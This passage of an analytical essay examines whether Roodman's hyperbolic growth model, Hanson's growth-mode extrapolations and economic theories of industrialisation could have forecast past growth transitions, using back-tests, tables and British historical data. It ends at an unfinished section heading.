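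When he fitted the model to the whole record from 10,000 BCE to 2019, actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. This close fit doesn't show that the model could have predicted the industrial revolution, because the data used to fit it included that period. In the back-test he therefore fitted the model only to figures up to 1700, simulated many possible paths for output after that date, and checked where the actual figure for 1820 fell among them. He repeated this for later dates, each time using all the data up to the previous one.

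World output in 1820, $741 billion in 1990 dollars, was at the 95th percentile of the model's simulated paths. One such result could be chance. But output was above the 90th percentile again in 1870, even though the model now included the fast growth up to 1820, and again in 1913. If the model were right and the results independent, the chance of three particular results in a row all being above the 90th percentile would be one in a thousand.

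Roodman's model underestimated growth during industrialisation and, once fitted to that growth, overestimated what came next. His plain-language account describes four low values since 1990, and the technical paper describes low values since 1960. He reposted the paper in May 2026, still dated June 2020, so its data stop in 2019.

A model with built-in acceleration did so poorly in 1820 because hyperbolic growth speeds up only as the economy gets larger, and in 1700 the economy was taking centuries to double. World output grew from $274 billion in 1500 to $397 billion in 1700. By a rough calculation, it would have reached about $496 billion by 1820 at the same percentage rate, and about $518 billion with B at 0.55, Roodman's estimate for the full record. Both forecasts are more than $200 billion too low.

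The back-test also leaves out the shift to farming, the first great transition. There are so few early figures, with 5,000 years between the first two, that the fitting procedure often failed until about 1500. It is therefore unknown whether the model could have predicted that shift, and better statistical methods would not help without better data.

### Was growth speeding up before 1700?

Everything so far assumes that B was above 0 before the industrial revolution. Ben Garfinkel's 2020 review, discussed in the first section, found little support for this in the early figures. He argued that Kremer's main result only confirms that population grows faster now than it used to, which nobody doubted. A sudden change around 1700 would produce the same result. Garfinkel also cited radiocarbon evidence suggesting that farming brought separate spurts of growth in different regions, which look more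 like a series of local events than one smooth curve.

The next table uses Roodman's own output figures to show how much the value of B matters. Both formulas start from the actual growth rate between 5000 BCE and 1 CE, and the rate then rises with output according to each formula's value of B.

| Period | Actual growth per year | With B = 0.55 | With B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
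| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.26% | 0.93% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.37% | 1.7% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 0.52% | 3.2% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 0.68% | 5.1% |
| 1820–1950 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 16% |

A B of 1 fits very badly, because it implies that the economy grew about as fast in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries as it does in the modern world. A B of 0.55 gives growth that is too fast for 1,700 years and then about right. The actual growth rate rose by a factor of about 2.5 between antiquity and 1700, which corresponds to a B a little under 0.3, but it slowed in the first millennium and picked up after 1000.

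This is why the distinction between B = 1 and B above 0 matters. The table supports Roodman's reply to Garfinkel that rejecting B = 1 does not rule out a smaller positive B. But it is only weak evidence for a positive B, because much of the increase comes from a few uncertain early figures. Someone in 1700 could reasonably have chosen any value of B from 0 to 0.5, and their forecast for the next few centuries would have depended heavily on that choice.

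Roodman tested whether errors in the ancient figures could explain his results. He lowered all the output figures in proportion to their uncertainty, so that the oldest fell by almost two-thirds, and then raised them in the same way. The median date at which output becomes infinite stayed between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that errors running in one direction have little effect on this result, but the test does not cover errors that differ from one date to the next, which could create or hide a change in growth.

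Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended the smooth curve on other grounds. A model with several separate periods of growth has a rate to adjust for each period and a date for each change, so it will usually fit better than a smooth curve, whether or not it is true. Christiano argued that each particular version of such a model should start with a lower probability to make up for this. He also found the mechanism behind steady acceleration more believable, since in most industries people learn by doing and improve on what they inherit. He thought historians had too many explanations for sudden changes in the past 10,000 years, none of them compelling.

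He made an exception for the start of farming. If the amount of food people find stays about the same while the amount they grow keeps increasing, growth in the total food supply will jump when farming becomes the larger part. He also accepted, at least provisionally, Garfinkel's point that the data are too poor to show whether growth was accelerating before the industrial revolution.

Christiano also suggested how steady growth in one place could look like a sudden change in the world total. Suppose a region with 1% of world output grows by 2% a year while everywhere else grows by 0.2%. After a century the region still has less than 6% of the total, and world growth has risen only from 0.22% to 0.30%. World growth reaches 0.67% after two centuries and 1.4% after three, although neither the region's growth rate nor that of the rest of the world has changed. A forecaster with only world figures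 would have seen very little change for the first hundred years, but regional figures would have shown the fast growth from the beginning.

Roodman also replied that to say one curve fits better than another, a researcher has to state how large the errors should be and whether one error makes the next more likely. Otherwise, any curve fits if one calls the leftovers noise. Roodman thought Garfinkel's criticism of Kremer went too far, because Kremer had at least checked his errors for such patterns. But the same standard counts against Roodman's own model. Its errors should be scattered, but they form long runs, high from 1820 to 1913 and low in recent decades. He conceded that growth may be best seen as speeding up in episodes.

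By the end, the three disagreed less than their initial positions suggest. None of them claimed that the figures before 1700 show a clear acceleration. Garfinkel's best guess was that growth in each era was mostly irregular, with a rough ceiling on how fast it could go. He regarded Robin Hanson's sequence of steady growth modes as the neatest alternative to the smooth curve.

### Why the curve gives no reliable date

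Suppose that Roodman is right and B was about 0.55 all along. A forecaster who knew this would still have had great trouble with the date. With B fixed, two output figures are enough to calculate when the curve reaches infinity:

years left = years between the figures ÷ ((later output ÷ earlier output)^0.55 − 1)

For a forecaster in 1700 looking back to 1500, this is 200 ÷ (1.449^0.55 − 1), or about 884 years. The dates below come from the same calculation with other pairs of figures from Roodman's series.

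| Forecast made in | Using growth since | Output becomes infinite around |
|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 5000 BCE | 770 |
| 1000 | 1 CE | 4790 |
| 1500 | 1000 | 2370 |
| 1700 | 1500 | 2580 |
| 1820 | 1700 | 2110 |
| 1950 | 1820 | 2020 |
| 2019 | 1950 | 2040 |

The forecaster in the year 1 would have expected an economic explosion in the eighth century. Instead growth slowed, and a thousand years later the predicted date had moved just over four thousand years further off. Between 1700 and 1820 it came nearly five centuries closer. Fitting the curve to all past data, rather than just the latest stretch, would reduce these swings. But all of these forecasters have the advantage of using a value, 0.55, that comes from data up to 2019, which nobody had at the time.

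Random shocks make the date even more uncertain. Roodman used the fitted model to simulate histories that all start from the true level of output in 10,000 BCE and differ only in their random shocks. In a sample of twenty, one took off to infinity by 3000 BCE, while others had not done so by 5000 CE. He imagines that in the early one somebody invented the wheel a thousand years sooner and other inventions followed. The median date across all possible histories was 1527, which is not far from the industrial revolution on this scale, but the spread of more than 8,000 years makes the median of little use for planning.

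Small differences in starting conditions can change long-run growth even in a model with no random shocks. Roodman simulated such an economy, in which labour, capital, skills and technology all feed one another. He ran it twice, changing the starting stocks of everything except labour by about 0.3%. In one run the economy stagnated for a very long time and then grew explosively around 1800, while in the other it never escaped poverty. He chose the starting values to produce this contrast, so the runs don't show how likely either outcome was. They do mean that a forecaster might need to know the state of the ancient economy to within a fraction of a percent, when the uncertainty in early population estimates is close to 100%.

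The model's predictions also depend on the starting date of the data. When Roodman fitted it to data from 1 million BCE onward, a simulated humanity starting then had a 98% chance of never taking off, but when he used only data from 10,000 BCE onward, a take-off was practically certain. He suggests that our ancestors may have been very lucky, since only the descendants of a lucky species are around to do the calculation, or that the model may be badly incomplete, which he thinks it surely is. He prefers the later starting date, partly because language had changed how ideas spread by then. But someone making a forecast when people still lived by foraging could not have known which version to believe.

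The model did worse when applied to income per head. In the median simulation, income becomes infinite by 6600 BCE. Living standards barely moved for thousands of years and then rose quickly, a pattern that a single accelerating curve cannot easily fit.

With any B above 0, a forecaster using the curve in 1700 would have correctly predicted that growth would eventually be faster, which most of the classical economists did not expect. This is the weakest kind of anticipation, and much of it comes from choosing a positive B, for which there was little evidence in 1700. The curve was much less accurate about how sudden the change would be. With B at 0.55, growth between 1700 and 1820 should have been about 30% faster than in the previous two centuries, but it was almost three times as fast.

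## Do past transitions form a pattern that predicts the next?

A single accelerating curve did little to predict how abruptly growth would change after 1700. Hanson instead described the economy as growing at one roughly constant rate for a long period, called a growth mode, and then switching to a much faster mode. Steady growth within a mode doesn't help predict when it will end. But if the switches resemble one another, their size and spacing might help predict the next. Hanson concluded in 2000 that the world economy would very likely enter a new mode within a century and might then double every two weeks.

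### Fitting the growth modes

Hanson used two formulas to describe 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BCE, most of them De Long's. The simpler formula adds up several exponentials, much as Christiano added a small, fast-growing region to a slow-growing world. An exponential that starts at a thousandth of the total and doubles every 900 years needs about ten doublings, or 9,000 years, to catch up with one that hardly grows.

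The best fit of this kind needed four exponential terms, one of which matches no recognised era. That term doubles every 58 years and falls between farming and industry. Hanson thought it appeared only because the actual transition was more gradual than a simple sum of exponentials allows.

The other formula lets the sharpness of each change vary. Economists call it a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, and use it to combine things that can partly replace each other:

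output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

If *a* is 1, this is the plain sum. The overall growth rate is a weighted average of the old and new rates, and *a* determines how quickly the weight moves from the old rate to the new one. The next table shows the weight on the new rate for three values of *a*.

| Size of new part compared with old | a = 2.4 | a = 1 | a = 0.094 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 0.002% | 1% | 39% |
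| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A hundred times | 99.998% | 99% | 61% |

With this formula three modes were enough. These are the results of both fits in the version of May 2000.

| Formula | Mode | Doubling time (years) | Largest part from | Doublings of world output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Foraging | 230,000 | 2 million BCE | 8.7 |
| Sum | Farming | 860 | 4700 BCE | 7.5 |
| Sum | Unnamed | 58 | 1730 | 3.2 |
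| Sum | Industry | 15 | 1903 | 6.3 so far |
| CES | Foraging | 224,000 | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| CES | Farming | 909 | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| CES | Industry | 6.3 | 2020 | 9.2 so far |

The fitted value of a was 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming, which implies a sharp transition. Hanson finds this reasonable because the two ways of life competed for the same land and labour. The value for the change from farming to industry was 0.094, which implies a very gradual one. By that formula, the weight on the industrial growth rate reached 10% around 1806 and will not reach 90% until about 2234. Because the transition is so gradual, the CES version can have an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years even though the actual economy of 2000 was doubling about every 15 years. In this version, industry did not become the larger part until 2020. Hanson acknowledged that much of what we would call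 the modern economy therefore has to count as the old mode.

In the abstract of a later revision of the paper, Hanson uses rounder numbers, reporting that each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before.

### From six years to two weeks

In the CES version, farming doubled output 246 times as fast as foraging had, and industry doubles it 144 times as fast as farming did. Hanson took a third case from animal evolution. Since about 550 million years ago, the mass of the largest animal has doubled roughly every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size roughly every 50 million. Together these rates imply that the largest brain doubled in size about every 34 million years, so foraging doubled output 152 times as fast as evolution had doubled brain size.

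If the next mode speeds up growth by one of these three factors, the doubling time falls from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year.

The plain sum gives a much wider range for the next doubling time, from 18 days to four years, because its extra mode adds two much smaller speed-ups to the list. Hanson preferred the CES version, which has the same number of adjustable parameters and fits modestly better, with a total squared error 8.5% smaller. Using it narrows the forecast range from eightyfold to less than twofold.

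The forecast also changed between versions. Hanson (1998), in a June message to a mailing list titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, thought the economy might switch within about 50 years to a doubling time of between one month and four years. By May 2000 the period was a century and the doubling time about two weeks. In the later revision, Hanson made the new mode faster still, with a doubling time "measured in days, not years", but wrote that the evidence only "weakly suggests" such a mode might appear. In its conclusion, which Holden Karnofsky quotes in *A note on historical economic growth*, Hanson wrote that the economy "could" go through this change, where the May version had "will likely".

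Hanson's best-known statement of the idea is *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. In its opening, Hanson expects a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson wrote on a blog that month that this was a bit too bold, since the last draft had said only that such a change "may" come. In the article's scenario, growth speeds up by a factor of 60 to 250, so that an economy now doubling every 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. Getting roughly a week to a month requires starting from the 6.3-year doubling time of the CES fit, a growth rate the world economy has never reached.

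### Dates that have already passed

To estimate when the next transition will come, Hanson assumed that each growth mode lasts until the economy has grown about as much as it did in earlier modes. The two ways of measuring that growth give dates decades apart.

One way to predict the next transition is to count how many times each growth mode doubled world output. In the CES version, farming added 7.6 doublings, and industry had added 9.2 by 2000. At 15 years per doubling, industry passed farming's total 24 years earlier, so the next mode should have arrived in 1976. Another way is to count how many times a mode's own part of the economy doubles after it becomes the largest. Farming's part doubled about 7.6 times. If the count for industry starts in 2020 and each doubling takes 6.3 years, industry would match farming by about 2067.

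| What stays the same across modes (CES version) | If industry is like farming | If it is like foraging | If it is like brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of world output | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
| Doublings of the mode's own part | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |

The plain sum adds 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. Three of these ten dates had passed before Hanson published them. Someone who had these figures in 1950 and took the pattern literally would have been wrong about the next several decades. According to the 2008 article, we seem "already overdue" for the next transition, or it should come around 2075 if brain growth is the right comparison. These two readings of the same data are about a century apart, counting from 1976.

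The later dates also depend on growth speeding up. For the 2072 date, world output must double 6.8 times after 2000, taking less than 11 years each time on average. By Roodman's figures, the first doubling after 2000 took 19 years. If every doubling takes that long, the date moves to about 2130.

Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), from the same period, used a quite different model, based on the supply of and demand for investment. That model put the start of very fast growth about a century and a half away.

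### Tests against data

Hanson checked both formulas by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. The plain sum forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version, the one behind the two-week forecast, gave only 22-fold, mainly because it put the arrival of industry at about 2060 instead of 2020. But its estimate of the industrial doubling time was nearly the same with data to 1900 (6.4 years) as with data to 2000 (6.3 years). Hanson concluded that forecasts of timing are less reliable than forecasts of growth rates.

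This is a real test, but an easier one than it may look. Industrial growth had been under way for more than a century by 1900, so the formulas had to forecast the continuation of a transition, not its start. Roodman's back-test from 1700, where the accelerating curve did badly, was harder in this respect. The 37-fold figure is also uncertain, by much more than the 5% error. It comes from De Long's preferred series, which includes his fourfold allowance for new kinds of goods since 1800. If a factor of two from that allowance falls in the twentieth century, growth without it was about 19-fold. Removing the allowance would change the forecasts too, because the data before 1900 include some of it.

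The agreement between 6.4 and 6.3 years also doesn't show that either is correct, because both estimate a rate that the economy was supposed to approach later. Treder (2005), in *Next Big Thing*, quotes Hanson as still expecting this approach, with the doubling time falling slowly to about six years. The years since 2000 are therefore a new test. The fitted numbers for the CES version imply growth of about 5.5% a year by 2020 and a 2.7-fold rise in output between 2000 and 2019. Output only doubled, and adding De Long's allowance at its average rate would raise that to only about 2.3-fold. Growth didn't speed up as predicted, so the rate forecast has done poorly so far too, though two decades are a short time in a transition that lasts four centuries.

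Hanson later looked for support in prehistory. His blog post *Testing My Growth Model* argues that if the switch to farming was about as smooth as the switch to industry, growth should have picked up gradually from around 100,000 years ago, without the burst of creativity that many archaeologists used to believe happened about 50,000 years ago. New finds seemed to fit this prediction. Hunters in South Africa had made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than anyone had thought, and people in Jordan had lived in a large settlement 20,000 years ago with tools typical of much later sites.

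However, the 2000 paper found that the switch to farming was sharp. With the parameter *a* at 2.4, the growth rate does not double from its foraging level until about 7900 BCE. It doubles by roughly 80,000 BCE only if *a* is set to 0.094, the value for industry. The finds therefore support a looser idea than the one Hanson fitted, and they would fit a smoothly accelerating curve just as well. They are also evidence about tools and houses, which may have changed long before output did.

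### What two or three cases can show

The forecast of a two-week doubling time looks precise because the three past speed-ups, by factors of 152, 246 and 144, are so close together. But one of them comes from brain growth, which Hanson admitted is not directly comparable with economic growth, and excluding it leaves two cases.

A standard calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that the speed-ups, measured in doublings, follow a bell curve across transitions, and that the past cases are fair samples from it. The next speed-up should then fall within the following range 95% of the time.

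| Cases used | Range for the next speed-up | Doubling time, starting from 6.3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry | 0.9 to 39,000 times | 7 years to about an hour and a half |
| Farming, industry and brain growth | 48 to 650 times | 7 weeks to 3.5 days |

If a forecast uses only the two economic transitions, the data do not rule out a next growth mode slightly slower than the current one. Nearly all of the forecast's precision comes from including the growth of animal brains.

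The cases also depend on how one divides up the past. Hanson starts the foraging mode 2 million years ago with about 10,000 people. If the same growth had instead begun 200,000 years ago, closer to the appearance of modern humans, foragers would have doubled their numbers about every 22,000 years. Farming would then have been only 25 times faster than foraging, and foraging about 1,500 times faster than brain growth. On those figures, the next doubling time could be anything from a day and a half to three months. In the 2008 article Hanson also considered a still earlier era, the growth of the universe after the big bang, and called the identification of such eras very speculative. A different thing grows in each era (the universe, brains, population, output), and only someone who already knows about farming and industry could pick these out as one series.

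Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* describes the same history more roughly and reaches another forecast. It puts yearly growth at under a hundredth of a percent in the stone age, a fraction of a percent under farming and single digits under industry, and it expects double digits next. At 10% a year, output doubles in about seven years, roughly 180 times the doubling time in Hanson's forecast.

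Christiano's complaint about the flexibility of models with several periods applies here too. Each version has eight numbers to adjust, far more than the best hyperbolic curve. Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the plain sum and 1.7% for the CES version, compared with 10% for that curve. Hanson included the unnamed 58-year mode only because it improved the fit.

It is also unclear why the pattern should hold. Roodman points out that the plain sum, taken literally, implies that every mode already existed among our ape-like ancestors 2 million years ago but was too small to notice. This can't be right for industry. If its part of the economy had always doubled every 15 years, then before about 1430 it would have been smaller than one person's bare subsistence. Hanson offered a better mechanism, in which a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or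 density, or once people have had enough chances to discover it. That could explain why transitions happen, but not why the necessary sizes should be evenly spaced or why each mode should be 150 or 250 times faster than the last.

Forecasters distinguish an outside view, based on statistics from similar cases, from an inside view, based on the causes at work in the case at hand. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was wary of extending a pattern in results past a change in whatever produces them. Computer chips, for instance, improved at a steady pace while humans designed them, but that pace is a poor guide to what happens once much faster minds design them. He asked why growth transitions occur, why they have been similar, and whether the same causes still operate. Without answers, nobody should be surprised if the series stops, just as house prices fell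 after a long rise.

Hanson was fairly modest, putting the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. That still makes it at least as likely as not to continue, which seems a lot of confidence to draw from so few cases. Karnofsky's position is close to Hanson's in practice. He sees no very strong reason for the growth modes to follow a pattern in their timing or speed, but accepts the extrapolation as a best guess about what to expect if they do.

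Yudkowsky also objected that people can choose whichever set of cases suits them, which he called "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Hanson groups a future leap in machine intelligence with the arrival of farming and industry, which did happen, while a sceptic had grouped it with prophecies of a new world, which have mostly failed. Statistics can't settle which class is right. Hanson replied that he had never rested his case on this one projection. His reply is fair, because the 2008 article gives a separate economic argument that machines able to do most human mental work would greatly speed up growth, and that argument would stand even if the pattern were an accident.

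### Could a forager or a farmer have used this method?

Hanson expected readers to find the forecast too fantastic to take seriously. He replied that a similar forecast before either earlier transition would have sounded just as fantastic. He did not work out what such a forecast would have been, but it can be calculated from his numbers. The table below shows what imaginary forecasters would have predicted from the CES estimates for everything before their own time, if they assumed that the next speed-up, and the number of doublings before it, would match an earlier case.

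| Forecaster | Earlier case used | Forecast doubling time | Fitted doubling time | Forecast date | Fitted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forager | Brain growth | 1,500 years | 909 years | 1.6 million CE | 4856 BCE |
| Farmer | Brain growth | 6.0 years | 6.3 years | 9700 CE | 2020 |
| Farmer | Foraging | 3.7 years | 6.3 years | 3200 CE | 2020 |

The method predicts the speed of growth after the next transition impressively well. A forager would have predicted it to within a factor of two. A farmer whose economy took nine centuries to double would have expected it to double within six years after the next transition, which would have sounded absurd but been much closer to the truth than anything the classical economists expected. Even compared with the world's actual doubling time since 1950, about 18 years, the farmer's prediction is off by only a factor of three to five, when the doubling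 time shortened by a factor of about fifty. The method fails completely at predicting dates. The forager's prediction is 1.6 million years late, and the farmer's is at least a thousand years late.

Hanson is right that sounding fantastic is no argument against a forecast of this kind, but it isn't evidence for one either, since the prediction of an infinite population in 2026 also sounded fantastic. The forecasts of speed are accurate only because the three speed-ups are similar, and that similarity is the coincidence that suggested the pattern in the first place, so they don't count as three further successes.

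The imaginary forecasters also have information that no real forecaster could have had. A forager would have needed to know how fast brains had grown over 550 million years, and to think of comparing this with the growth of the human population. Even then, a single speed-up could not have shown that speed-ups tend to be alike. A farmer in 1700 would have had two speed-ups to compare, but one of them was the switch to farming, and nobody then had the estimates of world population or output needed to tell how large it had been.

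## Are there warning signs before growth speeds up?

Hanson's method could not have predicted when the industrial revolution would happen. A forecaster would have needed evidence about individual parts of the economy. In Hanson's fitted model, a transition begins as one small activity that grows much faster than everything else. If real transitions begin this way, someone who measured that activity separately could notice it long before it affected total output.

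### How a fast-growing sector stays hidden

Suppose that an economy grows by 0.1% a year, about the pace of the farming era. It contains a new sector that produces only 0.1% of output but grows by 2% a year. Total growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by each part's share of output:

total growth = 0.1% × (old share) + 2% × (new share)

The new sector gains on the old economy by 1.9% a year, which gives these results.

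| Years from start | New sector's share of output | Total growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.11% |
| 200 | 4.3% | 0.18% |
| 211 | 5.3% | 0.20% |
| 300 | 23% | 0.54% |
| 364 | 50% | 1.05% |
| 500 | 93% | 1.87% |

Total growth takes about 211 years to double from 0.1% to 0.2% a year, and the new sector takes about 364 years to reach half of output. The sector grows more than sevenfold in the first century, but total output is then only 0.6% higher than if the sector had grown as slowly as the rest of the economy, and only 4.4% higher after two centuries. World totals for 1700 may be off by 25%, so no one could detect the change from figures of that quality.

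Someone who measured the sector itself would see it double every 35 years and could project when it would dominate, but the date depends heavily on the growth rate. At 1.5% a year the sector would take 493 years to reach half of output, and at 2.5% it would take 288. Its starting size matters much less, since a twofold error in it moves the date by only 36 years. A forecaster would therefore mostly need to know how fast the sector will grow over the next few centuries, which its past growth may not show.

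### What three theories would have an observer measure

In this example the new sector exists from the start. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) explains how it could be absent until just before growth speeds up, using a model with two ways of making the same good.

1. The farm technology uses land, labour and capital, and the amount of land is fixed.
2. The factory technology uses only labour and capital, so it can expand without running short of land.
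3. Both technologies become more productive over time, for reasons outside the model. While everyone uses the farm technology, population growth absorbs the gains and wages stay flat.
4. Firms start using the factory technology only when it is profitable at current wages and capital costs.

The condition for opening a factory is:

factory productivity > (r/θ)^θ × (w/(1 − θ))^(1 − θ)

Here w is the wage, r is the cost of renting capital, and θ is the share of a factory's income that goes to capital, set at 0.4. The right-hand side stays constant as long as wages and capital costs do. Factory productivity keeps rising, so it must eventually pass this level. Once it does, nearly all labour and capital move to factories within three generations.

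Before that point there are no factories to count, and output per worker is flat. An observer looking for warning signs would have to estimate the productivity of a technology that nobody yet finds worth using, and calculate its cost at current wages and interest rates. An engineer with a prototype might be able to do this. In the simulation, factory productivity grows by about 1.2% a year, so a design half as productive as it needed to be would be about 58 years from use.

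Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020), in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, applied the model to England between 1245 and 1845, using estimates by the economic historian Gregory Clark. In their simulation, the new technology already employs 12% of workers and 31% of capital in 1745, the first period in which it is profitable. But they chose that date, by giving the technology just enough productivity to be profitable then. Its earlier productivity has no effect on their results, because nobody was using it. A forecaster would have needed to know that earlier productivity, but the historical data do not include it.

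The simulation also suggests that progress in farming would have been little help in predicting when the new technology would become profitable. English productivity in the old technology peaked in the fifteenth century and then fell. When Hansen and colleagues assume that it kept rising instead, the new technology still becomes profitable in 1745, because the population grows and brings wages back to their usual level.

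Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, describe a slower build-up in three stages. At first, technology improves slowly and population growth absorbs all the gains. Then technology improves faster, and income per head begins to rise even though the population is growing quickly. Finally, families become smaller and income per head rises rapidly. They attribute these changes to two forces. Larger and better-educated populations improve technology faster, and faster technological change makes education more valuable. Once education is valuable enough, parents choose to have fewer, better-educated children, who speed up technology again.

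To predict when growth will speed up, an observer would have to measure population, the pace of technical change and how much more educated workers earn, and know how fast technology must improve before parents start paying for schooling. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every 100 million people add 0.03 percentage points to the yearly improvement in technology, and that parents start paying for schooling when the improvement reaches 0.2% a year. That takes about 670 million people, which the world passed around 1720 on the population estimates Kremer used. If parents wait until the improvement reaches 0.3% a year, it takes a billion people, which the world reached around 1820. An observer could not tell from population figures before 1720 which threshold was correct.

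In the model of Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, the date depends on how well a society rewards invention. The number of new ideas in each period is:

new ideas = δ × (π × workers)^0.75 × (existing ideas)^0.5

Here δ is a constant, and π is the share of output that goes to inventors, which in the model is also the share of workers who look for ideas. Patents, prizes, patrons and secure property can raise π. The power of 0.75 allows for several people finding the same idea, so doubling the number of inventors yields only 68% more ideas. With these values, ideas accumulate fast enough to overcome the shortage of land, and some industrial revolution is inevitable.

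In Jones's simulation, the timing of the rise in living standards depends on the share of output paid to inventors, which is 0.4% in the nineteenth century and 5% in the twentieth. If it had stayed at 0.4%, the great rise in living standards would have come more than 300 years later. The number of new ideas per year grows about 110,000-fold from the earliest period, which begins in 25,000 BCE, to the twentieth century. Jones attributes a factor of 108 to the larger population, 4 to earlier discoveries and 245 to better rewards for inventors.

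We would therefore need to measure inventors' pay, but Jones had no data on it. He assumed that π was 5% in the twentieth century and worked out what earlier values would make the model match estimates of world population. Any error in those estimates affects his earlier values of π, as does any other cause of population growth that the model omits.

This series would have misled even someone who had it at the time. It fell from 0.9% in the eighteenth century to 0.4% in the nineteenth, just before its large rise. It had also been close to 0.5% between 4000 and 3000 BCE, when there were too few people for better rewards to produce many ideas. An observer would have had to consider institutions and population together, and even then could not have foreseen the rise from the series as it stood in 1890.

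All three theories identify something that changes before or during the transition. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* that the industrial revolution needed no special cause. In their model, people make new goods by modifying an old one or combining up to four, and each attempt has a small, fixed chance of success. Ten goods allow 385 attempts, while twenty allow 6,195. The variety of goods therefore grows very slowly for a long time and then very quickly, even though people keep tinkering as before.

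If Koppl and colleagues are right, the takeoff had no trigger to look for and happened in Britain largely by accident. An observer could still count the kinds of goods and see that variety was growing faster. But to predict the date, they would need a good estimate of the chance of success, and anyone who extends an accelerating curve faces the same difficulty. Koppl and colleagues fitted their model to world output from 1 CE to 2015, so its close match with history depends on data from the takeoff itself.

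### Signs before and during British industrialisation

Broad measures of Britain's economy changed very little before 1780. In Angus Maddison's estimates, which Hansen and Prescott quote in 1985 dollars, output per hour of work rose only from $0.82 in 1700 to $0.84 in 1780, then reached $1.21 by 1820. Several narrower measures changed earlier.

Faster growth in the number of scientific journals is one possible warning sign. According to figures Hanson cites from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, the number of journals doubled about every 30 years between 1650 and 1750 and every 15 years after that. In 1750, world output was doubling about once a century. By 1780 there would have been about twice as many journals as the earlier rate implied, and anyone with access to good libraries could have counted them.

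Hanson chose journals because their doubling time was close to the one the world economy later reached, and he regards the match as weak evidence that science drove the new growth mode. Nobody in 1780 could have chosen journals for that reason, because the later rate was still unknown. Important discoveries also doubled about every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, so a researcher looking back can find a measure of science to match quite a range of economic growth rates.

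Coal gave a much earlier sign, since it already supplied half the energy of England and Wales soon after 1700. How important that looks depends on how much woodland a ton of coal is taken to have replaced. Wrigley compares the energy in the two fuels and puts it at a hectare (about 2.5 acres) for each ton burned in a year. Tepper and Borowiecki (2015), in *Accounting for breakout in Britain*, compare prices instead. A year's firewood from one acre cost as much as 7.6 tons of coal, so by their method a ton replaced only about an eighth of an acre, nearly twenty times less than Wrigley's figure.

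The price comparison allows for coal being a poorer fuel than wood, and by this measure coal's direct contribution to escaping the Malthusian limit was small. Tepper and Borowiecki accept that coal may have had larger indirect effects, for instance by attracting industry to the coalfields. Even someone who followed coal mining closely would have needed a theory of what coal was replacing to know whether the growth of mining mattered for the whole economy.

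Historians disagree about when the share of workers outside farming rose. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry and his colleagues put it at 42% in 1522, 61% in 1700, 63% around 1760 and 68% around 1800. Clark's estimates give only about 41% in the 1650s. If both are right, a fifth of the workforce left farming in less than half a century, which Tepper and Borowiecki find implausible. On the Broadberry figures, the share rose most well before industrialisation and had almost stopped rising by the time industrialisation began, whereas on Clark's there was no noticeable rise before 1660.

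Tepper and Borowiecki combine several of these changes into one measure, the fastest rate at which the population could grow without making people poorer:

sustainable population growth = (productivity growth + capital share × growth in capital per worker) ÷ land share + growth in usable land

Suppose that productivity rises by 0.4% a year and nothing else changes. If landowners receive 20% of national income, each 1% increase in population lowers income per head by 0.2%, so the population can grow by 2% a year without income per head falling. If landowners' share falls to 10%, the population can grow by 4% a year with the same productivity growth. Moving workers out of farming reduces that share, so it can help to end the Malthusian pattern as well as being a result of growth.

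Britain's population never grew by more than about 1.5% a year. Once the sustainable rate stayed above that, population growth could no longer use up all the gains, and incomes had to rise.

| Period | Sustainable population growth per year | Productivity growth per year | Land share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1700 | 0.8% | 0.14% | 25% |
| 1700–1760 | 1.9% | 0.31% | 23% |
| 1760–1780 | 0.5% | 0.04% | 22% |
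| 1780–1800 | 2.8% | 0.41% | 19% |
| 1800–1830 | 4.3% | 0.57% | 16% |
| 1830–1860 | 13.2% | 0.88% | 11% |

This is probably the best warning sign of the group. It rose sharply after 1780, while growth in income per head between 1780 and 1830 was at most a tenth of a percentage point faster than a century earlier. It would have given observers several decades' notice of the rise in incomes. Coal accounts for only about 0.1 of the 2.8 percentage points in 1780–1800 and 0.5 of the 13.2 in 1830–1860. Most of the increase came from better technology and reduced dependence on land.

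But the measure was already above 1.5% between 1700 and 1760, and then fell by almost three-quarters. An economist who had followed it would have expected incomes to take off in the first half of the eighteenth century and given up the idea by 1780, just before the lasting rise began. Tepper and Borowiecki attribute the fall to slower productivity growth, perhaps because of the Seven Years War and the American Revolution. They note that without this interruption the figures could look like a smooth curve from 1600 onwards.

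The measure also depends on modern estimates of productivity, capital and rents, which nobody had in 1780. The first cotton mills were already running by the time the measure rose permanently, so even perfect figures would have helped people detect the transition early rather than anticipate it.

### Why the same signs give false alarms

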